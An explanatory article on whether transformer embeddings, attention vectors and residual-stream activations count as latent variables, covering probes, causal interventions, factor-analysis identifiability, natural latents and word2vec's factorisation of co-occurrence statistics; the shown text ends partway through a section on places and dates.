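# Latent variables in neural networks: embeddings, attention vectors and the question of world models

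## How a transformer turns text into vectors

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. Almost all the well-known ones are transformers, a network design introduced in 2017. A transformer represents text internally as vectors, which are lists of numbers, and it adds, multiplies and compares these vectors to compute its probabilities. Researchers often call the vectors "latent variables", a statistical term for unobserved quantities that would explain the observed data. Some go further and hold that the vectors together make up a model of the world. Whether either description fits depends on which vectors are meant and how the network produces them.

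*Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), uses the example phrase "So long and thanks for", after which a model might give "all" a probability of 0.44 as the next word and "the" 0.33. To generate text, a program picks a word according to those probabilities, adds it to the end of the phrase and runs the network again on the longer phrase. These left-to-right models are the most common kind today. They are also called "decoder-only" because they use roughly half of the original transformer, which had an encoder and a decoder.

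### One sentence through the network

*Transformers Converge to Invariant Algorithmic Cores* (Schiffman, 2026) uses the unfinished sentence "The key next to the cabinets" as a test prompt. The next word should be "is" rather than "are" because "key" is singular. A network that matched the verb to the nearest noun, "cabinets", would wrongly choose "are".

The software first cuts the text into tokens. A token is a word or part of a word, and common English words mostly get one token each, so this prompt has about six. Other languages tend to need more tokens per word. Jurafsky and Martin count 27 tokens for the 12 words of a German title by Einstein. Every token has a number in a fixed vocabulary, and that number picks out one row of a large table, the embedding matrix. This step is the embedding lookup, and the row it returns is the token embedding. *Understanding Transformers and Attention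 Mechanisms* (Serret, 2026) gives the size of the table for Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as about 128,000 rows of 8,192 numbers each, or a little over a billion numbers.

The lookup ignores context, so the token "key" gets the same row in a sentence about doors as in one about pianos. It also ignores word order, so the network needs another source of information about position. One simple method is to add a second vector that represents the token's position. Other designs build the distance between tokens into the attention step, described below.

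From here on, each of the six positions carries a running vector, the residual stream. The network consists of a stack of layers, and every layer adds something to the stream. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) writes the update for one position as a plain sum:

h(new) = h(old) + attention output + feed-forward output

The vector has the same number of entries at every layer. In GPT-2 Small, an early OpenAI model, it has 768 entries and passes through 12 layers. In the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, it has 5,120 entries and passes through 64 layers. Each layer adds to the vector instead of replacing it, so what an early layer added stays available to later ones unless another addition cancels it.

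Attention is the only step that moves information between positions. In the example, the last position starts as the embedding of "cabinets", which is plural, while the singular subject, "key", is four places back. If the network is to favour "is" because the subject is singular, attention has to carry information about "key" to the last position, either directly or through the positions in between.

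Each layer does this with several attention heads in parallel. A head computes three vectors from the stream at each position: a query, a key and a value. (This "key" is unrelated to the word in the example.) The query represents the information sought at the current position, and the head compares it with the keys at other positions. The values are the content that is passed on. The better a position's key matches the query, the more of its value goes into the sum that the head adds to the stream. In a decoder-only model, a position can draw only on itself and earlier positions, so the vectors at "key" contain nothing about "cabinets" and do not change as the sentence continues.

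The feed-forward step then processes the vector at each position separately. It expands the vector, applies a simple nonlinear function and shrinks the result back to the original length. The original transformer expanded each vector from 512 numbers to 2,048, and its nonlinear function set negative numbers to zero. Normalising steps between these operations keep the numbers in a workable range.

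After the last layer, the network uses only the vector at the final position to make its prediction. It multiplies this vector by the unembedding matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. Many models reuse the embedding matrix here, so a token scores highly when its embedding lines up well with the final vector. The softmax function then turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to one. In Schiffman's example, "is" got 0.51 and "are" got 0.06, with the rest spread over all the other tokens.

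The vector at the position of "cabinets" represents different things at different layers. In an earlier draft of their textbook, Jurafsky and Martin (2025) note that the residual stream represents the current token in the lower layers and usually the following token in the highest layers, because the network is trained to predict the next token. The phrase "the vector for a word" is therefore ambiguous unless the layer is specified.

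### What training fixes and what each input changes

All the tables in this account contain weights, the numbers that training adjusts. These tables are the embedding matrix, the matrices that produce queries, keys and values, the feed-forward matrices and the unembedding matrix. Textbooks call some of these numbers "biases" rather than weights, and call the whole collection "parameters". Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion of them, and Meta trained it on more than 15 trillion tokens.

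During training, the network receives a stretch of real text and gives probabilities for the next token. The training program then calculates a penalty, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the token that actually follows. With the figures above, the penalty would be about 0.67 if the text continued with "is" and about 2.8 if it continued with "are". The program adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the penalty, and repeats this process many times. The text has no labels marking nouns as singular or plural, so if the weights come to encode grammatical number, it is because doing so lowered the penalty. Developers usually follow this next-token training with further rounds that teach the model to follow instructions and work through problems, which also change the weights.

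Activations are the numbers that the network computes for a particular input. They include the residual stream at each position and layer, as well as the queries, keys and values. Changing one word of the prompt changes the activations at that position and later ones, but not the weights. In ordinary use, the weights also stay fixed throughout a conversation with a chatbot, so any information the system gains about the user or the conversation must be in the text and the activations computed from it.

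Token embeddings are both weights and activations, which causes some confusion. The row for "key" is part of the weights, fixed once training ends. When the lookup copies that row into the residual stream, the copy becomes the starting activation for one position in one sentence. The same 8,192 numbers therefore hold information about the word drawn from the whole training text and serve as the input for working out the word's role in that sentence. A claim that is true of the network's weights may not be true of its activations, and confusing the two is a common mistake in arguments about latent variables.

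### Reading a vector and changing it

A single activation vector means nothing to the naked eye. Researchers have two basic tools for finding out what such a vector encodes.

The simpler method is the probe. Suppose a researcher wants to find out whether a network tracks whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. *The Philosophy of Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2026) describes the usual procedure. The researcher runs many sentences through the network, records the activation vector for each at a chosen layer, and labels each vector "singular" or "plural" according to the sentence's grammar. The researcher then fits a simple function, the probe, to predict the label from the vector. A linear probe multiplies each number in the vector by a coefficient, adds up the results, and predicts "plural" if the total exceeds a threshold. If the probe does well on sentences that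 were not used to fit it, the vector carries information about grammatical number. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), reports that this kind of work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of what researchers can read from a network's activations.

A probe cannot establish whether the network uses that information. The researcher chose the label and fitted the coefficients, and the later layers may not use the direction that the probe found. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined transformers that count objects in images. In the final layer, a probe could read the count from the vectors at the objects' positions with high accuracy, yet swapping those vectors for others did not affect the answer. In the middle layers, probes recovered little about the count, but swapping the vectors changed the answer.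 A probe's score can therefore overstate or understate a vector's role in producing the answer.

To test for use, researchers turn to an intervention: they change an activation while the network is running and check whether the output changes as predicted. Schiffman did this with the sentence about the key. In the later layers of six language models, from GPT-2 Small up to the 32-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, there was a single direction in the activations at the last token that tracked the number of the subject. The intervention reflects the vector along that direction:

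h′ = h − 2[(h − μ) · q] q

Here q is the direction, written as a vector of length one, and μ is the average activation. A vector that lay three units from the average along q on the singular side now lies three units away on the plural side, and its components at right angles to q are unchanged. This change lowered the probability of "is" from 0.51 to 0.01 and raised the probability of "are" from 0.06 to 0.75. Over the full set of prompts, all six models gave the higher probability to the wrong verb even more consistently than they had given it to the right one before the change.

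Probes and interventions work best together. In *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number*, Hao and Linzen (2023) trained linear probes to detect subject number in BERT, a 2018 transformer that fills in blanks using the words on both sides. They then used the probes' coefficients as the directions to reverse. BERT had conjugated 91.7% of the verbs correctly. After the reversal at its eighth layer, it got 84.6% of them wrong. Damage to the network could also change its output, so Hao and Linzen tested for this. Changing the same few directions at words that have no grammatical number did not harm BERT's predictions for those words, whereas changing the same number of random directions made the predictions drastically worse.

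*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) applies the same reasoning to the inside of a probe. It breaks activations down into features, which are properties of the input that the network encodes. It then separates the features that only the probe uses from those that both the probe and the model use. Deleting the shared features flipped the model's output far more often than deleting the same number of probe-only features. Many of the features that made the probe accurate had little effect on the model's behaviour.

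A failed intervention proves very little, because the information may be somewhere else in the network. When Hao and Linzen took their directions from the position of the subject and applied them in BERT's top three layers, nothing changed. The top layer still used number, but the information had moved to the verb. When they took the directions from the verb's position instead, accuracy at the top layer dropped to 7.6%. An intervention can also fail because the network holds the same information in more than one place. This probably happened in Schiffman's second task, in which a model has to complete "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Deleting the relevant part of the activations at the last token left the models' answers largely intact, but deleting it at the repeated name as well brought performance down towards chance.

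The evidence that networks represent grammatical number is about as strong as any in this field, because probes can read it and changing it changes the verb in the expected way. But grammatical number is a fact about the sentence. Millière and Buckner point out that tracking such facts is a task within language, and that it is a further question whether a network trained on text also comes to represent the objects and events the text is about. A vector that encodes "the subject is singular" does not by itself show that the network represents keys or cabinets.

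We still need to ask which of these vectors (token embeddings, queries, keys, values and the residual stream) are latent variables in the statistician's sense, and whether together they amount to a model of the world.

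## What makes something a latent variable

In statistics, a latent variable is a quantity that a model uses to explain the data but does not appear in the data. In intelligence research, for example, the data are people's answers to test questions. People who do well on one question tend to do well on others, and psychologists explain this by assuming that people differ in an ability that nobody has recorded.

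The usual notation is x for the observed data and z for the latent variable. A latent variable model has two parts: p(z), the probability of each value of z before any data come in, and p(x|z), the probability of the data given that value. Together they give the overall probability of the data:

p(x) = Σ p(x|z) p(z)

The sum runs over all the possible values of z. If z can fall anywhere on a continuous scale, an integral replaces the sum.

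### A coin of unknown type

Suppose half the coins in a bag are fair and the other half land heads 90% of the time. Someone takes out a coin, flips it twice and gets two heads. Here x is the pair of flips and z is the coin's type. A fair coin gives two heads with probability 0.25 and a biased coin does so with probability 0.81, so

p(two heads) = 0.25 × 0.5 + 0.81 × 0.5 = 0.53

The probability that the coin is biased is the biased coin's share of that total. The even prior odds cancel out, which leaves

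p(biased | two heads) = 0.81 / (0.81 + 0.25) ≈ 0.76

The coin's type is the latent variable, and 0.76 is an estimate computed from the data. If the second flip had been tails, the estimate would have been about 0.26, but the coin's type would have been the same. Anyone who has seen the two flips can calculate the estimate exactly but can't be certain of the type from them alone.

The coin's type also explains why the flips are related. A single flip lands heads with probability 0.7, the average of 0.5 and 0.9. Two flips both land heads with probability 0.53, rather than the 0.49 expected if they were unrelated, because a first head is evidence for the biased coin and so makes a second head more likely. For someone who knows the type, the first flip gives no information about the second. Statisticians call this local independence. Bollen (2002), in *Latent Variables in Psychology and the Social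 Sciences*, describes it as one of the most common ways to define a latent variable. Under this definition, the observations become independent when the variable is held constant.

After two heads, the probability of a third is about 0.81. A program could produce that number by estimating the coin's type, or it could look it up in a table that lists the right probability after every sequence of flips. The prediction would be the same either way. (If the hidden quantity can change from one step to the next, the model is a hidden Markov model, and the running estimate is a belief state.)

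### Activations are computed from the data

A transformer's activations are like the 0.76, because the network computes each of them from the weights and the text by fixed arithmetic. *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) makes the same distinction for psychological tests. It separates the formal latent variable, a symbol in the model's equations, from the operational latent variable, such as the weighted sum of answers that a psychologist reports as someone's level of extraversion. The paper points out that this sum is not latent, because it is a function of the observed answers.

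Other definitions in Bollen's survey lead to the same result. Under Peter Bentler's 1982 definition, a variable is latent only if the model's equations provide no way to write it as a function of the observed variables alone. Bollen prefers a looser test, under which a variable is latent if the sample has no values for it in at least some cases. Temperature was latent in this sense before there were accurate thermometers. But a researcher with access to a network can record all its activations. Bollen also excludes quantities that are the same for every case, because they are not variables, and that rules out a trained network's weights.

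Some networks, such as variational autoencoders, are designed as latent variable models and so contain latent variables in the strict sense. To generate an image, a variational autoencoder draws the latent variable, a random vector z, from a fixed distribution, usually a Gaussian (the bell curve). A decoder network then turns z into probabilities for the pixels. A second network, the encoder, estimates z for an existing image by outputting a mean and a spread, which describe the values of z that could plausibly have produced that image.

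An ordinary language model has no such z. It computes the probability of each token directly from the tokens before it, without summing over hidden possibilities, and the product of these probabilities is the probability of the whole text. Its activations may still estimate something latent. For instance, a letter only partly reveals its writer's mood. If a network's activations track that mood because doing so helps predict the next word, the mood is the latent variable and the activations are an estimate of it.

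### Other uses of the word "latent"

In machine learning, "latent" has at least three other meanings besides a hidden cause such as the coin's type.

In one sense, a latent variable is a compressed code. A plain autoencoder, without the random z, compresses an image into a short vector, then tries to rebuild the image from it. Engineers call the short vector a latent code and the set of possible codes a latent space. Principal component analysis, a much older method, does something similar by replacing many scores with a few weighted sums that preserve as much of the variation as possible. Borsboom (2006) objects to psychologists who treat such sums as causes. If the "Big Five" personality traits were principal components, they could not cause anyone's test scores, because the analyst computes them from those scores.

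A variable that explains the observed data is a cause, while one computed from the data is a code. In an example from Borsboom and colleagues, dominance leads a person to agree with the statement "I would make a good military leader". Researchers construct socioeconomic status from income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise changes someone's status rather than resulting from it.

"Latent" can also mean any activation between a network's input and its output. The entire residual stream is latent in this sense, regardless of what, if anything, it represents.

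Finally, a "latent" can be a unit of a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that researchers train on the activations of the network they want to study. The autoencoder represents each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few directions from a learned list of many thousands. Each direction corresponds to one latent, whose weight is zero for most inputs. Researchers hope each latent will match a single recognisable feature, such as mentions of a particular city, but the training does not guarantee this. The weights are computed from activations, which are computed from the text, so they are not hidden causes either.

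### Why latent variables are often not unique

Even a latent variable model that fits the data perfectly may have rivals that fit just as well. The standard example is factor analysis, which goes back to Charles Spearman's work on intelligence in 1904. It treats each observed score as a weighted sum of a few unobserved factors, plus noise:

score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + noise

Rohe and Zeng (2020), in *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference*, give the example of an exam on which an analyst finds two factors, linguistic intelligence (f₁) and logical-mathematical intelligence (f₂). Suppose one question has a weight of 0.2 on f₁ and 0.8 on f₂. Now define two different factors:

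g₁ = (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and g₂ = (f₂ − f₁)/√2

The factor g₁ is something like general ability, and g₂ is a leaning towards numbers over words. The question has a weight of about 0.71 on g₁ and 0.42 on g₂, and the predicted score is the same as before for every student. The analyst has rotated the axes by 45 degrees, and any other angle would work equally well. If the original factors are independent Gaussians with equal variance, so are the new ones, and both pairs fit any exam data equally well.

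This problem is specific to Gaussian factors. Rohe and Zeng cite James Clerk Maxwell's theorem that the Gaussian is the only distribution for which independent variables look the same after every rotation. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data can determine their axes, except for the factors' order and signs, and statisticians then call the axes identified. Rohe and Zeng prove that Varimax, a rotation method from 1958, can find these axes when extreme values are more common than in a Gaussian. A factor that is zero in more than five-sixths of cases always meets that condition. When they plotted the principal components of 300,000 *New York Times* articles, the points formed streaks radiating from the centre, and Varimax aligned the streaks with the axes.

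Activation vectors raise the same problem. The 768 numbers in GPT-2 Small's residual stream are coordinates along one set of axes, and the features that matter may lie along others. Query and key vectors are not uniquely determined either, because a change to one can cancel a change to the other. Sparse autoencoders rely on the assumption that most features are absent from most inputs, which is much like the assumption that makes Varimax work. They are less likely to find a feature that doesn't fit this assumption.

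The data may not show whether a latent variable is continuous or categorical. Borsboom and colleagues cite David Bartholomew's result that a model with five continuous factors can produce the same means, variances and covariances as a model that sorts people into six types. Those statistics alone could not distinguish the Big Five traits from six personality types. A good fit also does not prove that a latent variable exists. In 1978, Wood treated coin tosses as answers to test questions and found that they perfectly fitted the Rasch model, a standard model of ability.

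The values of latent variables are also uncertain. Even with the right model and the right axes, a psychologist cannot determine a person's exact position from a handful of answers. Bollen notes that this uncertainty can disappear as the number of observations grows without limit. In the coin example, the probability that the coin is the biased type is 0.76 after two heads in a row and more than 0.99 after ten.

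LeJEPA is a training method that gives related observations similar vectors while keeping the overall distribution of the vectors Gaussian. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) proves that it recovers a world's latent variables up to a linear map, for a broad class of worlds in which those variables change over time with added random noise. A linear probe could therefore read each variable from the vector, but the map can mix the variables, so no single coordinate has to match any one of them. The theorem depends on LeJEPA's training objective, which differs from next-token prediction.

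### Are latent variables real?

If several sets of latent variables fit the same data, perhaps none of them is real. Researchers in psychometrics, the study of psychological measurement, have argued about this for decades. In a 1984 passage quoted in *Cognitive Constructivism and the Epistemic Significance of Sharp Statistical Hypotheses* (2010), the statistician Brian Everitt held that latent variables can never be more than what the observed variables contain. On this view, "verbal ability" is shorthand for how scores on certain tests rise and fall together. Everitt still thought the concept could be useful. The dispute continues. Replication Index's *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) complains that many psychologists remain uncomfortable with latent variables, and cites a 2023 article that compared them to the Easter bunny.

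Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden defend the realist view, on which a latent variable exists whether or not anyone measures it. They first argue that it must be more than a score. Suppose a test has three questions, a, b and c. If the variable is just the score, then a and b measure one variable, b and c measure another, and it makes no sense to claim that the whole test measures a single ability. Nor could anyone justify giving different people different questions to measure the same thing.

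Their main argument is that one can only be wrong if there is something to be wrong about. A psychologist who concludes from test scores that John is more intelligent than Jane may be mistaken, and the theory even gives the probability of a mistake. In the coin example, 0.76 counts as an estimate because the coin really is of one type or the other.

A constructivist, who sees latent variables as products of the human mind, can reply that a model only has to fit the observations, not be true. Borsboom and colleagues respond with two models that fit equally well, one with a single latent variable and one with two that are correlated. If "true" means only "fits", then assuming that one model is true is the same as assuming that the other is. A researcher could then estimate the correlation between two latent variables while assuming that there is only one. Borsboom and colleagues admit that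 this need not bother a constructivist, who never took the variables to be real, and claim only that realism is the natural reading of what analysts do. Their argument about what the word "estimate" commits people to is good, but it cannot establish that any particular latent variable exists, since a model of ability also fitted Wood's coin tosses, which involved no ability.

Their realism also has a limit that matters for neural networks. A five-factor model of personality describes how people differ, but this doesn't imply that five factors are at work inside each person. Each person might need a different model. The philosopher Naftali Weinberger objected that a latent variable can be a cause only if it is a cause within each person. Borsboom (2015), in *What is causal about individual differences?*, credits Weinberger with spelling out the strong assumptions behind such models.

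Probes have the same weakness, because a direction that separates singular sentences from plural ones only describes differences between inputs. But researchers can also intervene on a single run of the network, which nobody can do with a person's intelligence.

### When two models must share a latent variable

Despite this freedom, people with different brains and histories seem to form many of the same concepts. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and Lorell (2025) ask when two models that make the same predictions must share a latent variable. They imagine two reasoners, Alice and Bob, who agree on the probabilities of two observable parts of the world, X₁ and X₂, but may explain them with different latent variables. Each explanation must be complete, meaning that X₁ and X₂ are independent given its latent variable. Alice wants to be sure that her variable, Λ, is a function of Bob's, whichever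 variable he uses.

Wentworth and Lorell prove that she can be sure of this if and only if Λ meets two conditions:

- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ.
- Redundancy: X₁ alone is enough to determine Λ, and so is X₂ alone.

They call a variable that meets both conditions a natural latent. The temperature of a gas at equilibrium comes close. You can work it out from any sizeable chunk of the gas, and given the temperature, the detailed states of two well-separated chunks are independent. The coin's type is not a natural latent over two single flips, because one head leaves the type uncertain. Over two batches of 100 flips it very nearly is, because you could work out the type from either batch with near certainty.

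To prove this, first suppose that Λ is natural. Bob's variable accounts for everything that X₁ and X₂ have in common. That includes Λ, since Λ can be worked out from either one, so Bob's variable must determine Λ. Now suppose that Alice has her guarantee. Bob can use X₁ as his latent variable, because X₁ and X₂ are independent once X₁ is known. He can also use X₂, for the same reason. Alice's variable must therefore be a function of X₁ and also of X₂, which is the redundancy condition.

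The result also holds approximately when the conditions do. In one worked example, Carol flips a coin of unknown bias 1,000 times and notes whether heads or tails came up more often, then repeats this with a second batch of 1,000 flips. Seeing the second batch leaves an average of 0.058 bits of uncertainty about the majority in the first (a fair coin flip has one bit). The theorem guarantees that the coin's bias determines Carol's majority to within about 0.12 bits.

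An earlier version of the paper, from March 2025, used a weaker redundancy condition. For two observables, it required only that X₁ and X₂ carry the same information about Λ, even if neither determines its value. Wentworth and Lorell noted there that a natural latent would still qualify with an unrelated coin flip attached, so two natural latents could differ by random noise. A computer-checked proof has since shown that if some variable approximately meets the weaker conditions, another approximately meets the stronger ones, with an error at most a fixed multiple of the first variable's error.

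The essay *Why Care About Natural Latents?* applies the idea to neural networks. Alice models a series of numbers as rolls of a die with an unknown bias, while Bob predicts the same numbers with a large network. If a researcher finds activations in Bob's network that mediate between the first 100 numbers and the next 100, those activations must approximately encode the die's bias, though they may encode other things too.

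But "encode" may not mean much here, because a vector that stored the first 100 numbers would also mediate, and it would encode the bias only as the raw data do. The theorem is more informative when the vector is much smaller than the data. It also requires Alice and Bob to agree on their predictions and on how to divide the world into X₁ and X₂. Many pairs of observables have no interesting natural latent. Because an exact natural latent is a function of the observed data, Bentler's definition would not count it as latent. A latent variable and its estimate become the same when there are enough data to determine the variable's value.

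### Questions to ask about any vector

Five questions help decide whether a vector in a network should be called latent, and in what sense. Schiffman's direction for subject number, which changed "is" to "are" after "The key next to the cabinets", illustrates them.

1. Does it vary with the input? Weights do not, so they cannot be estimates of anything about a particular text. The activation along Schiffman's direction does vary, because it differs between singular and plural subjects.

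2. Does the network infer it or look it up? A lookup returns the same row for a token in every sentence. At the word "cabinets", the network has to work out the number of a subject that came four words earlier, so this is inference.

3. What does it estimate? There has to be something for the estimate to be right or wrong about. Here it is the grammatical number of the subject, which anyone can check without opening up the network. It is barely a latent variable, though, since the words on the page usually settle it.

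4. Is it identified? If other axes would fit equally well, a single coordinate has no meaning of its own. Schiffman's direction does not depend on the choice of axes, because its effect on the verb picks it out.

5. Does later computation use it? Here it does, as Schiffman's intervention showed.

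## Token embeddings: parameters that carry word statistics

In the strict sense, a token embedding is a parameter of the model, not a latent variable. The network looks it up instead of inferring it and gets the same row in every context, so the embedding cannot be an estimate of anything in the text at hand.

### A model of text with a real latent variable

Arora, Li and colleagues (2016), in *A Latent Variable Model Approach to PMI-based Word Embeddings*, describe a model of text that has both kinds of quantity. At each step t, the text has a topic, represented by a vector cₜ that they call the discourse vector. It drifts by a small random amount from one word to the next. Each word w in the vocabulary also has a vector v(w), which never changes. The probability of a word depends on how well its vector lines up with the topic:

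Pr(w at step t | cₜ) ∝ exp(cₜ · v(w))

The dot product multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. Suppose the topic is cooking, and the topic vector has a dot product of 2 with the vector for "oven" and 0 with the vector for "senate". The next word is then e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely to be "oven" as "senate". A few hundred words later, the topic may have drifted to politics and the odds may have reversed, but the vectors for "oven" and "senate" will not have changed.

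The discourse vector is latent in the statistical sense. No one observes it, and Arora and colleagues average over its possible values to get the probability of two words occurring together. The word vectors are parameters, but a reader would also need them to estimate the topic from the text. In a simplified version of the model, the most probable discourse vector for a run of words is the sum of their word vectors, rescaled to length one. A word vector corresponds to the biased coin's 90% chance of heads in the coin example, which is also a fixed number used in the estimate.

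The softmax at the end of a transformer has the same form, with the rows of the unembedding matrix as the word vectors. The final vector takes the place of cₜ, but the network computes it from the text.

### Why people call embeddings latent anyway

Many researchers use "latent" more loosely. Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Neural Word Embedding as Implicit Matrix Factorization*, describe the entries of word vectors as "latent, and treated as parameters to be learned". *Understanding Composition of Word Embeddings via Tensor Decomposition* (2019) restates the discourse model and lists both the discourse vectors and the word embeddings as latent variables. Arora and colleagues themselves describe word vectors both as latent and as parameters.

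There is a reasonable case for calling word vectors latent variables. Nobody observes a word vector, and training estimates it from text, much as a psychologist estimates an ability from test scores. Bayesian statisticians also treat any unknown number as a random quantity. Arora and colleagues do this when they assume that the directions of the word vectors were drawn from a Gaussian distribution before the text was generated. On that view, a word vector is a latent variable with a single value for the whole body of text, while the discourse vector has a new value at every word.

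The looser usage does no harm if it is clear what the variable describes. A word vector summarises how a word is used across all the training text, and it can reflect accurately or inaccurately which words tend to occur near which others.

### How word2vec compresses a table of word pairs

Word2vec, which Google researchers released in 2013, produces word vectors without a deep network, so it is easier to analyse than a transformer. In its best-known form, it gives every word two vectors, w for when it is the word of interest and c for when it is a neighbour, or context. The program collects pairs of words that occur within a few places of each other. For every real pair, it makes k fake ones by keeping the word of interest and replacing the neighbour with a random word. Training adjusts the vectors so that 1/(1 + exp(−w · c)) gives the probability that a pair is real.

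Levy and Goldberg worked out where this training leads. Write #(w,c) for the number of times the pair occurs in the text, #(w) and #(c) for the totals for each word, and N for the number of pairs altogether. The program makes about k · #(w) · #(c)/N fake copies of the pair. The best possible probability is the real pairs' share of the real and fake pairs together, which means that exp(w · c) should equal the number of real pairs divided by the number of fake ones. Taking logarithms gives

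w · c = log [#(w,c) · N / (#(w) · #(c))] − log k

The first term is the pointwise mutual information, or PMI. It is zero when two words occur together as often as chance would predict, positive if they occur together more often, and negative if less often.

The table below uses invented counts, with the PMI in brackets.

| | snow | beach | month | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December | 16 (0.47) | 4 (−0.92) | 20 (0) | 40 |
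| January | 8 (0.47) | 2 (−0.92) | 10 (0) | 20 |
| July | 6 (−0.92) | 24 (0.47) | 30 (0) | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 30 | 60 | 120 |

For "December" and "snow", the fraction is 16 × 120 / (40 × 30) = 1.6, and its logarithm is 0.47. "January" is half as common as "December" but has the same PMI with every context, because PMI corrects for frequency.

Two numbers per word are enough to reproduce the whole table. For example, "December" and "January" can have the vector (0.47, −0.92) and "July" the vector (−0.92, 0.47), with the vectors (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, 0) for the contexts "snow", "beach" and "month". If k is 1, the dot product of each word vector with each context vector equals the PMI in the corresponding cell. "December" and "January" have the same vector even though the table has no count of how often they occur together.

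Mathematicians call this factorisation because it expresses one large table as the product of two smaller ones. With real text, the fit is approximate. Levy and Goldberg's table for English Wikipedia had 189,533 rows and as many columns, or about 36 billion cells, and word2vec had to fit it with 100 to 1,000 numbers per word. With k set to 1, word2vec's training score was 31% away from the best possible value at 100 numbers per word and 7% away at 1,000. The training allows larger errors on rare pairs than on common ones. GloVe, a method Stanford researchers published in 2014, fits the logarithms of the counts directly.

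The discourse model suggests why short vectors work. If the topic drifts slowly, neighbouring words share a topic, so words whose vectors point the same way tend to appear together. Arora and colleagues prove that in their model the PMI of two words is approximately the dot product of their vectors divided by the number of entries in each vector. When they fitted vectors to PMI values from three billion tokens of Wikipedia, the average error was 17%.

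The axes are arbitrary, like those of the factors in an exam, because rotating all the word and context vectors together leaves every dot product unchanged. Most findings about word vectors concern distances and angles, which do not depend on the choice of axes.

A transformer learns its token embeddings along with all its other weights by predicting the next token, so the word2vec formula does not carry over exactly. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the factorisation account to next-token prediction and finds that concepts emerge as principal components of the training data's statistics. In *Vocabulary embeddings organize linguistic structure early in language model training*, Papadimitriou and Prince (2025) tracked the embeddings of two open models, Pythia 12B and OLMo 7B, during training. Their arrangement soon correlated strongly with measures of meaning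 and grammar. The vectors of common words such as "the" settled first, while those of rare words kept some trace of their random starting values.

### Analogies

Word2vec became famous for arithmetic with words. If you take the vector for "king", subtract "man" and add "woman", the nearest word is often "queen". An early explanation used ratios of the probabilities that other words appear nearby. The word "food" is about equally likely near "king" and near "queen", while "he" is more likely near "king". Similarly, "food" is about equally likely near "man" and near "woman", while "he" is more likely near "man". If the ratios match for every neighbouring word, then the differences between the logarithms of the probabilities also match, and so do the differences between the vectors.

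In *On the Emergence of Linear Analogies in Word Embeddings*, Korchinski, Bahri and colleagues (2025) explain why the ratios should match. In their model, each word has a list of yes-or-no attributes, such as royal or feminine, and each attribute independently affects which other words appear nearby. The probability of two words occurring together is then a product with one factor per attribute. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, so each attribute adds its own fixed step to the vector. Going from "king" to "queen" changes the same attribute as going from "man" to "woman", so the vector changes by the same step in both cases.

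The model also accounts for a surprising 2020 finding that analogies still worked after researchers removed every sentence containing both words of a pair such as "king" and "queen". The feminine attribute affects how often a word appears with thousands of others, so deleting a few pairs hardly changes the vectors. Korchinski and colleagues object to Arora and colleagues' assumption that word vectors have no preferred direction, because it implies that all the main components of the PMI table are equally strong, but in real text their strengths vary widely.

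### Why the months form a circle

When researchers plot a language model's vectors for the twelve months along their two main directions of variation, the months form a circle in calendar order. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the circle from word counts. Their measure of association is close to PMI. With P(i,j) as the probability that words i and j occur near each other, it is

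M(i,j) = [P(i,j) − P(i)P(j)] / ½[P(i,j) + P(i)P(j)]

Suppose the association between two months depends only on the interval between them, so that January and February go together as strongly as November and December. In a table of the twelve months, each row is then the row above it shifted by one place. The principal components of any such table are waves. If association fades smoothly with the interval, the strongest two are a wave that rises and falls once a year and the same wave shifted by three months. Month number m therefore has the coordinates

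(a cos(2πm/12), a sin(2πm/12))

These are twelve points on a circle of radius a, 30 degrees apart. The next two components trace a smaller circle twice a year.

Storan, Tolias and Miolane (2026), in *Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry*, checked this on 17 million tokens of Wikipedia. The interval between two months alone accounted for 87% of the variation in how strongly they were associated, and the typical step from one month to the next around the main circle was 31 degrees. Their theory also covers other symmetries. They recovered a rough arrangement of celestial objects on the sphere of the sky from four old astronomy books totalling 131,000 tokens. Karkada and colleagues found that the vectors for historical years form an open curve, since years do not repeat, and that those for US states vary gradually across the map. *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language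 Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (2026) treats categories similarly, with association weakening as concepts get farther apart on a family tree.

Karkada and colleagues erased every entry for a pair of months from a table of word statistics covering 25,000 words. The months' vectors, each with 1,000 numbers, still formed a circle in the right order ("May" was left out because it has other meanings). Seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach" were enough to restore the order, but the number words "one" to "seventeen" were not.

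To explain this, Karkada and colleagues use a model whose latent variable is the time of year, t, that a passage is about. Each word i has a season tᵢ, and the word becomes more likely as t approaches tᵢ. Given t, the words are independent, which is the local independence that psychologists look for in test answers. Here too, the word vectors carry the parameters. A month's place on the circle is its tᵢ, which is the same in every text. Working out t for a particular passage is a separate task that a table of vectors cannot do.

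Context affects the circle of months in language models too. Karkada and colleagues found that when a prompt made clear that "May" meant the month, the arrangement of the months' vectors became more circular from layer to layer. The token "May" has one embedding for all its meanings, and later layers can separate them.

### Places, dates and social groups

A linear probe can use vectors like these to estimate roughly where a place is and when a person died. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on 39,585 places and 37,539 historical figures that other researchers had compiled to study language models. He represented each name by the average of its words' vectors from word2vec, GloVe or a similar method, and fitted a linear probe on part of the data. On names not used in the fitting, the probe accounted for 50% to 59% of the variation in latitude and longitude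 and 42% to 57% of the variation in year of death.

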